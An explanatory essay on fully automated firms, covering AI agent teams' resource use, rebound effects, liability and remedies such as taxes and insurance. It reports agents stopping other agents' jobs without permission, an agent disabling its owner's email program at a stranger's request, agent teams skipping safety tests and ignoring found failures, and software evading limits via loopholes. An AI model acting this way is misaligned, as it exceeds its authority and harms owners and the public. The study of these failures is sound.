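Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. These interventions were usually associated with higher total scores, so the agents that interfered least did not always use the budget best.

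Simple organisation removed much of the loss. In the computing setting, groups of four and eight outscored the single agent when an extra agent directed them and ranked jobs by value, but groups of sixteen did not. At the clinic, better instructions raised the share of urgent patients that Opus 5 teams booked on time, with displaced patients rebooked, from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for one agent. But separate companies have no common manager to rank their needs, so a government or an agreement would have to do it.

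Agents that all receive the same accurate information can still leave resources unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, simulated two servers, one of which had just recovered from a fault. In the last round, nine jobs remained; the recovered server could handle six and the other could handle two. When nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that the recovered server worked, they all chose it, so they finished six jobs and left the other server idle. With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without saying how to use it, spread the demand better. Automated firms that run the same software could similarly crowd into one river basin while another had water to spare.

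These experiments don't test the production web directly, because their agents suffer when the resource fails. Firms that had no use for farmland wouldn't have even that reason to hold back. The experiments also leave out owners, prices and courts, which limit what real firms can take.

### Less waste, or just more production

Automation can also reduce environmental damage. Software can plan shorter delivery routes, detect a leaking pipe within minutes or stop a furnace from running too hot. Fuel and materials cost money, so a firm that pursues profit closely has a reason to do all of this. The IEA estimates that AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption, if firms and governments overcome the obstacles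 to adoption. AI could make batteries and solar panels cheaper by speeding up research, but it can also make oil drilling cheaper.

Some of the saving disappears when lower costs encourage people to use more, which is called the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Suppose software cuts the fuel that a haulage firm needs for each delivery by 20%. If cheaper deliveries bring in 10% more orders, the firm's fuel use falls by only 12%, so the rebound cancels two fifths of the saving. If orders rise by more than 25%, the firm burns more fuel than before.

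In the example of the firm that sells at a price of 10, automation raised output by 25%. The software would have to cut pollution per unit by 20% to keep total pollution unchanged. For driving and home heating, most estimates put the direct rebound well below 100%, so better engines and boilers save energy overall. Those estimates may not apply to automation that makes a whole product much cheaper, because demand for driving and heating is easier to satisfy than demand for goods and services in general.

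AI computing may be an example of a very large rebound. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, people would have run at least fifteen times as many. But users also moved to more demanding tasks, such as making videos and running agents. Some of the growth in electricity use therefore came from new abilities rather than lower costs, so the two figures suggest a rebound but don't measure its size.

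The agency expects economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. That is about the same size as the possible 3% saving, and data centres also use energy. Whether AI lowers total energy use may therefore depend more on policy than on efficiency. The agency expects energy policies and technologies to have a much larger effect on demand than any growth from AI.

An automated firm's close focus on its metric could help most where environmental harm has a price. A busy manager may overlook a small charge for pollution, but software that recalculates costs every hour will include it. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) models data centres that respond to electricity prices in this way. Their demand changes those prices, but total energy use, price gaps and congestion on power lines change little after the second of six price updates.

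AI agents tend to treat a fine as a price. This is a fault when a rule is meant to prevent something entirely, such as poisoning a well, but a pollution charge depends on this response.

Suppose the firm that sells at 10 has to pay for all its damage, and the damage is 0.6 × q². Automation would then raise its output from about 3.6 units to about 4.5, and net welfare from 14.5 to 22.7. Cheaper production raises welfare instead of lowering it because the firm's costs now include the damage. The charge doesn't have to be exact to help. If the firm paid for only half the damage after automation, it would make 6.25 units and net welfare would be 19.5, far better than the −10 with no charge.

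The same close attention to cost becomes a problem if the charge misses part of the damage. If the software could replace the taxed smoke with an equally harmful but unmeasured waste at no extra cost, the firm would avoid the charge, return to 10 units and bring net welfare back to −10. A human manager might also think of this, but software that tests thousands of changes to a process could find the substitution even if nobody was looking for a way to avoid the charge.

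## Who is to blame when no one chose the outcome?

Suppose the software that runs a fully automated dairy saves money by cleaning the tanks less often, and forty people fall ill. People will ask who caused the illness, who is morally to blame, who must pay the victims and who can prevent another outbreak. In a small dairy run by its owner, the owner may be the answer to all four questions. In the automated dairy, the software's cleaning schedule caused the illness, but perhaps nobody deserves blame if the owners tested the software well and had no warning. The company will usually have to pay anyway, because it sold contaminated milk. The person best placed to prevent another outbreak may be an engineer at the software supplier.

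### Many hands and learning machines

Blame was hard to place long before software made decisions. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about the decision, and blaming the whole organisation lets each member off lightly. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have refused.

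He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. A company board relies on that excuse when it stops supervising its software because rival boards have stopped. The excuse may well be true, and Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process depends on it being true. But it only explains why the outcome is hard to prevent, and the board still made its own decision.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. Programmers, managers, hospital staff and the manufacturer all had a part in the overdoses. Nissenbaum added three other obstacles to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability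 for them. She also distinguished accountability from the duty to pay, since a company can compensate a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience, unlike programs that people write line by line, create a "responsibility gap". They can cause harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer and the operator may be unable to foresee or control what it does. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered them.

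The main reply is that whoever deploys a system they cannot predict is answerable for deploying it. Someone who keeps a tiger cannot predict when it will bite, but they know it might, and they chose to keep it. The same is true of a company that gives an unpredictable program control of a chemical plant.

This reply closes much of the gap, but it blames people for taking a risk, and some risks are reasonable. Suppose 10,000 firms each run well-tested software with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one disaster that year. A firm whose software causes one was no more careless than the others. It can still owe its victims money, but its owners hardly seem to deserve more blame than the owners of the other firms.

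### The flash crash

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell classify AI risks by accountability, asking whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people act together and whether they mean to cause it. Five of the six types refer to what a technology's creators intended. Those five would miss a harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible, so the first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers it. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which they blame on interactions between many companies' trading programs.

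The official investigation, by staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave one company a larger role. According to their report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market. These contracts follow the price of large American companies' shares. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

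With that setting, the program sold faster as trading volume rose. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, it would try to sell 900. If 80,000 had, it would try to sell 7,200. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, partly because other programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them.

The price of the futures contracts fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes, and almost no buyers were left. An automatic safety system at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price recovered. Many individual shares kept falling. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. *TASRA* credits people with reversing the damage, which is true of the cancelled trades, but an automatic pause stopped the fall in futures. An investor who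 had sold at half the earlier price did not meet the 60% cut-off and had to bear the loss.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last orders at each price before slower traders could reach them. The official report drew partly on an early version of their analysis, so their conclusion is not fully independent support for it. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed up the official report by saying that "there was no one culprit".

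Five years later, prosecutors seemed to have found someone to blame. They accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged in its complaint that he had directly contributed to the crash, according to Nautilus. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to admit the allegations in the complaint in the related civil case, according to the CFTC. He had faced up to 380 years in prison. He received a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in jail, because he had helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

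Sarao's guilt doesn't show how much he affected the market, and someone facing 380 years in prison has strong reasons to accept a plea deal. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) re-examined the day in a different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blame market conditions and a large sell order carried out in a disruptive way. They think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it.

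Several parties therefore helped cause the crash, though none of them chose it. Somebody at the fund company picked a program that ignored price, other firms let their programs keep selling as buyers disappeared, and Sarao set out to deceive people. Critch and Russell are right that no one company was mainly responsible, but their summary leaves out human choices that investigators could identify within five months because they had a time-stamped record of every trade. The exchange could also halt the market. In the production web story, firms' records are unreadable and nobody can halt the firms, so the flash crash is better evidence of how such a harm might begin than of people being unable to stop it.

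### Teams of agents that leave safety to someone else

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible within a single firm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, they advised a business in a situation based on conduct that American regulators had punished. The teams' advice was better for business but less ethical. When an agent refused to help, the rest of its team stopped emailing it and carried on.

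Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference for the main model, Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the difference remained when Shen and colleagues compared only the proposals that attempted the task. Agents working on one narrow part of a task tended to overlook the ethical limits on the task as a whole.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below about $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. Software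 that stayed within the budget would miss at least half the cases.

A single agent usually leaned towards safety, while a team of one manager and eight programmers leaned more towards saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points between team and single agent, the smallest gap for any of the five models. So a firm can't assume that a team is safe because its model is capable or because the team did well on a different job.

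Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, so they found fewer dangerous failures. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Sticking to an assigned task is often sensible, since nobody wants a programmer to rewrite the whole system without asking. But if every agent sticks to its own task, nobody checks whether the parts are safe together.

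The table shows how much each change improved the share of sepsis cases caught relative to the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that improvement can be explained by more testing, more discovery of harm and more attempts to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
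| Group chat | 13, possibly chance | 74% |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 | 76% |
| Written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety document and agent in charge | 32 | 62% |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. An agent in charge of safety was allowed to change any part of the software. The document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious.

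The 84% figure is strong evidence for diffusion of responsibility on this task, but it has weaknesses. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

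An agent in charge of safety can stop a harm, but it can't compensate anyone. The results make it easier to blame the people who organise a team of agents, because they decide whether any agent is responsible for the whole. A company that knows about this problem and still gives no agent that responsibility has made a choice it can be asked to justify.

Outsiders can make blame even harder to assign. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of AI agents email accounts and wide control over their own computers, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program. Elsewhere, Shapira and colleagues describe this as deleting the owner's mail server.

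The candidates for blame include the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted power over its computer, and the company that trained the model. Cause, blame, prevention and payment are separate questions. The request and the agent's action together caused the damage. The person who made the request deserves blame if they understood what might happen. The owner and the developers could have prevented the damage by limiting what a stranger could tell the agent to do. Who should pay is a legal question, and more than one party may be liable.

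Another agent accepted a set of rules that an outsider could edit, then shared them unprompted with a second agent. The second agent's owner could be harmed by a decision that someone else's software made. In a third case, two agents correctly agreed that an email was fraudulent, but their agreement added little because both relied on the same weak evidence, an account that the sender claimed to have taken over. The researchers were looking for failures, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

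### A company answers for its software

Courts can often decide who is liable without settling the philosophical question of who is to blame. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a warning to companies that hand tasks to agents.

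The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The customer didn't have to identify which programmer had made a mistake or show that anyone had foreseen it. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but this one follows the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers. The same principle can apply to today's AI-run shops because an ordinary company is behind them. Andon Labs, for example, is the legal employer of the staff at its San Francisco shop.

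Criminal law fits automated firms less well, because many crimes require intention or knowledge, and courts usually find these in a person who acted for the company. If software does something that would be fraud if a person did it, and no human knew, prosecutors may have nobody whose state of mind they can attribute to the firm, though victims could still sue for their losses.

Victims may not recover much. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so a company with €100,000 that causes €1 million of harm can pay only a tenth of it. In a 1966 case before New York's highest court, a man owned ten taxi companies, most with two cabs each and only the minimum insurance. The court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs. The owner of a self-driving taxi fleet could put every car in a separate company, and software would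 make the paperwork cheap.

### Companies without members and software without owners

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to remove all people from a company. Someone sets up a limited liability company, a common American business form, with an agreement that it will do whatever a program decides. The founder then leaves, so the company has no members. Many state laws dissolve a company that goes too long without members. Bayern argued that a suitable agreement could prevent this, but other lawyers disagree. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, as *How to Count AIs* notes, but a limited liability company doesn't need directors.

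Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned in 2018 that such companies would be most successful at crime, because nobody can imprison a program. He thought a ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a state or country with looser rules.

Legal action can still be effective against a company without members if it owns anything. A court can freeze its bank account or appoint someone to take it over, and the state that registered it can dissolve it. The founder chose to release it, so the reply to Matthias applies to them, as it would to someone who let a tiger loose. That reply is less useful if the founder is dead or anonymous.

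Software that belongs to no company can also lose its owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers and pays its own bills. If the record of its ownership disappears, the newsletter can keep running. An ownerless business may also avoid tax, which would let it charge less than its rivals. Competition would then gradually replace those rivals with firms that nobody has to answer for.

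Fagan proposes a solution from property law. If the software runs on a server that only one person or company uses, that user should own it. If it runs on a large company's cloud service, the first person to gain access and take control could keep it. This gives people a reason to look for valuable ownerless software. Nobody will want a program whose damages exceed its earnings, so Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for capturing it.

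Maritime law offers another model. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage, even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose something similar for an AI system that pays for its own servers and outlives its owner. A court could seize the system's money or shut down its software without deciding whether it was conscious. This could be harder to enforce than seizing a ship, which can't be copied and must eventually enter a port, because a program could send its money abroad or leave a copy running on another server.

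Sometimes nobody can tell which system acted. *How to Count AIs* describes a man who lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the change.

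Not knowing which agent caused a harm is often less of a problem than it looks when a firm is fully automated. If all the agents work for one company, a victim can sue that company without knowing which agent made the mistake. The problem is serious when agents from several firms contribute to the harm and each firm can plausibly blame another. Identifying the agent also matters for prevention, since nobody can correct or switch off a system they can't find.

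### Harm made of lawful acts

A lawsuit against the right company will fail if the company broke no law. At the German petrol stations described earlier, margins rose when two neighbouring stations both used pricing software. Competition law in Europe and America generally forbids agreements to raise prices, but two programs may each learn not to start a price war without ever making an agreement, so drivers can lose money even though no station has committed an offence.

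*TASRA* gives an invented example in which employers all use the same software to predict whether applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to live. The police also use the software to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests then seem to confirm its predictions. Regulators struggle to ban the software because it uses public information.

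The harm comes largely from every employer using the same program. Suppose ten employers each turn away half of all suitable applicants. If they decide independently, all ten reject about one applicant in a thousand, but if they use identical software, all ten reject half. Each employer rejects the same number of people in both cases, so one employer's records wouldn't reveal the difference. Discrimination law could help if the software disadvantaged people because of their race or sex, but not if it disadvantaged them because of a trait the law doesn't protect.

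Courts have found ways to divide liability among many companies. In 1980 California's Supreme Court considered the case of women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. The women couldn't tell which manufacturer had made the pills, so the court allowed them to claim damages from each one in proportion to its market share. Their claims still depended on the drug being defective. When every company's contribution to a harm is lawful, the law has to change before a court can divide liability among them.

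### Would cheap goods defeat the law?

In Critch's story, cheap goods protect the production web from legal challenge, because American courts judge competition cases mainly by harm to consumers. The law does strongly protect low prices. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that a firm accusing a rival of predatory pricing must show that the rival sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses later. An automated firm with very low costs could undercut everyone without selling below cost, and so easily defeat such a claim.

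Even within competition law, low prices are only a partial defence. Price-fixing is illegal even if the agreed price is reasonable. Courts also consider harm to suppliers and workers. In 2022 a federal judge blocked a merger between two large publishers, Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, because it would have reduced authors' pay.

Critch also overlooks most of the law that deals with the harms in his story. A factory that poisons a river can't use the low price of its products as a legal defence.

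| Branch of law | What a court or regulator asks | Do low prices excuse the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Did it weaken competition? | Often, if it covers its costs |
| Environment | Did it pollute or take water without permission? | No |
| Injury and product safety | Was it careless, or was its product defective? | No |
| Property and nuisance | Did it damage other people's land or health? | No, but closing it may cost too much |
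| Accounts and tax | Did it keep true records and pay what it owed? | No |
| Company law | Did it meet the conditions for being a company? | No |

The law on accounts matters most for the story because auditors in it can't follow what the firms are doing. A regulator can act against a firm without understanding its transactions. American law has required listed companies to keep accurate books since 1977, so failing to produce them can itself be an offence. Rules against money laundering could also apply to the firms' digital currencies.

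These laws still leave gaps. A firm that buys farmland at the market price violates nobody's rights, even if a thousand other firms do the same and food becomes unaffordable. Low prices could also protect the firms politically, because voters who enjoy cheap goods may not want new laws. This point about voters is a better version of Critch's argument than the one about competition cases.

Courts may also hesitate to close a business that is clearly doing harm. In 1970 New York's highest court heard a complaint from people living near a cement plant that covered their homes in dust and shook them with its blasting. The court agreed that the plant was a nuisance. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the lasting damage to the neighbours came to $185,000, so the court let it keep operating if it paid them. A judge asked to shut down the firms that supplied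 a whole country's food would have to make the same comparison, and the more people depended on those firms, the stronger the case would be for letting them pay damages and keep operating.

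## What could keep automated firms answerable to people?

Courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm, and they may hesitate to close a firm that many people depend on. Other remedies would act earlier, by changing what a firm aims at, who owns it or what it has to pay for. Each addresses a different failure, so a pollution tax, for example, would not stop a firm's software from misleading its directors.

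| Failure | Remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The metric omits things that matter | More objectives, limits, human checks | People who notice what is missing |
| Owners want more than profit, but the firm pursues only profit | Shareholder votes, wider ownership | Owners who pay attention |
| The harm falls on outsiders | Taxes, strict liability | A measure of the damage, or proof of who caused it |
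| The firm can't pay for the harm | Compulsory insurance | Insurers who can judge the risk |
| Many firms cause the harm together | Audits across firms, binding agreements | Records that people can read |
| Countries compete to attract the firms | Treaties, charges on imports | Markets that the firms still need |

### More goals and firmer limits

Owners could give a firm's software several goals, such as reducing complaints, injuries and water use as well as raising profit, but somebody then has to decide exactly how much weight each one gets. If a bakery's software counts a complaint as a €20 loss, it will accept one whenever doing so brings in more than €20, whether the cause is a stale loaf or food poisoning. The software still gives no weight to anything left off the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which examines what happens to omitted goals, also found that people can get better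 results by revising the objective as they see its effects, but this requires somebody to keep monitoring them.

Another design leaves the software uncertain about its goal. *TASRA* describes "assistance games", in which a system tries to serve a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would make that behaviour a less reliable guide to their preferences, so the system has less reason to lie. The method can still fail if designers misjudge how behaviour reveals preferences, or if the technology changes what the person wants. In its simplest form it also serves only one person, while a firm affects customers, neighbours and owners who want different things.

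*TASRA* adds that software should behave more cautiously when many copies of it are running. Advice to eat lunch in Central Park is pleasant for one person but terrible if a million people receive it at once. Similarly, one firm can safely draw water from a river that a thousand firms would empty. Each copy would need at least a rough estimate of how many others are running.

Owners may prefer to keep profit as the goal and forbid certain actions, but the firm can then profit by evading the limits. Suppose a firm sells at a price of 10, its marginal cost is q when it makes q units, and each unit produces one barrel of waste. Without a limit, it makes 10 units. A limit of 6 barrels holds it to 6 units, where a little more output would earn a profit of 4 per unit, so any way of hiding a barrel for less than 4 is profitable. With a limit of 3 barrels, hiding one is worth 7. This value of an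 extra barrel is called the limit's shadow price, and it rises as the limit gets stricter, which strengthens the incentive to look for loopholes. A system that maximises profit will search for them just as it searches for cheaper materials.

People do this too. In 2015, American regulators exposed software that Volkswagen's engineers had written to recognise an emissions test and clean the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. Claude Opus 5 did a milder version of this in the vending-machine competition, when it rejected a price floor as possibly illegal but proposed dividing up the products.

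Plain prohibitions still help, as the test with a ban on coercion showed, but agents don't follow them reliably. If a firm's agents made a thousand regulated decisions a day and obeyed as often as the best model in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, about a hundred of those decisions would break the rules. Routine decisions may be easier than the test cases, however.

Some limits work whether or not the agent cooperates. For example, a bank can refuse every payment above €10,000. The agent could still split a €30,000 purchase into three payments, so the bank also needs to limit the total.

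### People who check the results

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" structure, in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people verify the result and answer for it. Their model of verification costs shows why people can't check everything, but they can check a random sample. Suppose an agent saves €3.50 by wrongly withholding a refund, and staff investigate a random 2% of such cases. If the agent's score falls by more than €175 for each case they find, wrongly withholding refunds lowers its score on average.

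To check an agent's work, staff should call the customers rather than read the agent's own account of it. Random checks work best for harms that appear quickly, such as a missing refund.

A check can also fail because nobody understands the system. In one of *TASRA*'s stories, a company's software learns to attract users by creating problems that only its products can solve. Worried staff arrange an outside audit, but the software is too opaque for the auditors to prove any harm, and no law requires the company to make it understandable. Critch and Russell therefore want firms to use systems whose decisions people can interpret. They cite research suggesting that such systems may perform nearly as well, although that research is from 2019 and concerns much simpler systems than today's agents.

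### Owners who want more than profit

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company should make as much money as it legally can and leave shareholders to support good causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could avoid it. Often they can't. For example, removing poison from a river costs far more than keeping it out. Hart and Zingales want companies to act on everything their shareholders care about, including other people's welfare, and to let shareholders vote on such choices.

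Suppose a dirty process earns a company €10 million more than a clean one but does €30 million of damage to strangers. A shareholder with one millionth of the shares gains €10 from the dirty process. If she cares about a euro of harm to strangers just a millionth as much as a euro of her own, the damage matters to her as much as losing €30, so she would choose the clean process if her vote decided the matter.

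A shareholder who would vote against making profit from harmful activity may still sell her shares to a bidder whose price includes that profit. Her own sale hardly affects whether the takeover succeeds, so she has little reason to refuse the money. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift. Shareholder votes also achieve little if fund managers cast them on savers' behalf and consider only returns, or if the software running the firm sends shareholders misleading reports.

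Wider ownership would protect people even if every owner were selfish. Suppose a company can make €10 million more by using a dirtier process that does €30 million of damage, spread equally across a country's population. If everyone in the country owns an equal share of the company, together they gain €10 million and lose €30 million, so they vote for the clean process. If a tenth of the population owns the whole company, the owners gain €10 million and bear only €3 million of the damage, so they vote for the dirty one.

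Public funds already spread ownership to some extent. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and Norway's fund has sold its shares in some companies because of severe environmental damage. Neither fund runs the companies it invests in, so these examples show that a state can share income from capital, but not that the public can control an automated firm.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, giving workers shares would do little to slow automation. In the earlier example with ten firms, the firms automate 66.5% of jobs, when 35% would maximise their combined profit. If workers received all the profits, the firms would still automate 63.6%. A firm also has no more reason to share its profits voluntarily than to fund a basic income on its own. The better argument for wide ownership is that it replaces lost wages.

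### A price set for welfare

A company that wants to serve people still has to decide what to charge. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, derive a rule for a company that is the only seller of an AI able to do certain human jobs. If it cared only about profit, it would set

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

where P is the price, MC is the marginal cost and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A socially minded company replaces the 1 with M:

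(P − MC)/P = M/ε

M = 1 − μ + μ × Σ gₕnₕ/q + κ × Σ nₕ/(wₕq)

Here q is the amount of AI labour sold and nₕ is the amount of competing labour that household h supplies.

| Part of M | What it represents | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wish for profit | Sets the usual profit-maximising price |
| −μ | The average weight on households' welfare, relative to profit | Lowers it, because cheaper AI benefits buyers more than it costs the company |
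| μ × Σ gₕnₕ/q | Who loses work; gₕ is positive for households that the company weights above average, usually poor ones | Raises it if AI competes mainly with the poor, lowers it if mainly with the rich |
| κ × Σ nₕ/(wₕq) | Falls in wages as a share of each household's earlier wage, wₕ; κ is the weight on avoiding them | Raises it |

Suppose the marginal cost is 50 and ε is 2. A company that maximises only profit charges 100. If μ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, M is 0.5 and the price is about 67. If the company also aims to protect wages, and this adds 0.5 to M at first, the price returns to 100. In an earlier draft, Lehr and Restrepo assumed that workers leave the affected jobs at a steady rate. If a tenth left each year, half would have gone after about seven years. With q and ε unchanged, M would then be 0.75 and the price 80.

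Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming AI could do each job at half the cost. In every occupation, the gain from cheaper production outweighed concern about who lost income. They conclude that a socially minded company should price close to cost, except perhaps in the very short run.

The rule covers only AI that is already well aligned, and it leaves out harms such as pollution. No company has to choose a positive μ, and one with strong competitors has little profit margin to give up. The advice therefore suits a dominant AI supplier better than an automated brickworks. Restrepo belongs to an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies whose social aims the paper discusses.

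### Taxes on pollution and automation

A tax can change what a firm does without changing its objective. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that whoever causes an external harm should pay a charge equal to it. Suppose a brickworks sells each unit for 20, spends q² to make q units, and causes 8 of damage to its neighbours with each unit. The government taxes it 8 per unit.

| Units made | Profit before tax | Damage, and tax paid | Profit after tax |
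|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 84 | 48 | 36 |
| 8 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Without the tax, the firm makes 10 units, and society gains only 20 once the damage is subtracted. With the tax, it makes 6 units and society gains 36, the maximum possible. The tax equals the damage, so the firm's after-tax profit equals the net benefit to society. Software that maximises only profit therefore chooses the output that is best for society as a whole, even if it has no data about the neighbours.

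Charges like this have worked on firms that people run. In 1990 Congress made American power stations hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they released, which put a price on the gas. By 2004 their emissions had fallen by about a third, even though they generated more electricity from coal. Inspectors could measure the gas at the chimney, but a harm such as misleading customers is harder to measure.

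The tax on automated jobs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose follows the same principle, but a tax office would have to know how much each firm had automated. It could estimate this from payrolls and purchase records. If the government spent the revenue on retraining and more workers found well-paid jobs, a smaller tax would be enough.

Lehr and Restrepo object that such taxes don't account for the market power of AI suppliers. A dominant supplier already charges well above cost, which slows automation and protects workers at buyers' expense. In the pricing example, where the marginal cost is 50, a tax of 10 per unit would raise the price from 100 to 120.

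The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns competition among firms that use AI and the other concerns a monopoly that sells it. In the earlier example with ten firms, software costs 30 per job and the right tax is 31.5. If the supplier's own cost is 10 and the other 20 is profit, its high price already discourages some automation, so the right tax falls to 11.5, provided the supplier's profit counts as much as anyone else's income. A government that ignored this profit would set the tax at 31.5, almost three times the right amount.

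### Strict liability and insurance

Taxes suit steady, measurable damage better than rare accidents. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Suppose an automated chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing its neighbours €50 million, or €50,000 a year on average. A safety valve that halves the risk saves an average of €25,000 a year, so it is worth buying for €20,000 a year, and a firm that had to pay for all the harm would buy it.

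A firm with only €1 million can't lose more than that, so the valve saves it an average of €500 a year and the firm doesn't install it. Compulsory insurance can fix this. An insurer covering the full €50 million has to charge at least €50,000 a year without the valve but could charge €25,000 with it, so even a poor firm saves money by installing it.

Insurance works only if the insurer can tell how safe the firm is, and an AI agent is harder to inspect than a valve. If the insurer can't tell, insurance may make people careless. In a 2004 study of American states, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but increased traffic deaths. A fault in one widely used model could also cause accidents at thousands of firms at once and bankrupt their insurer. Catalini and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect companies to compete by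 guaranteeing their agents' results, an arrangement they call "Liability-as-a-Service", which would reward whoever is best at verification.

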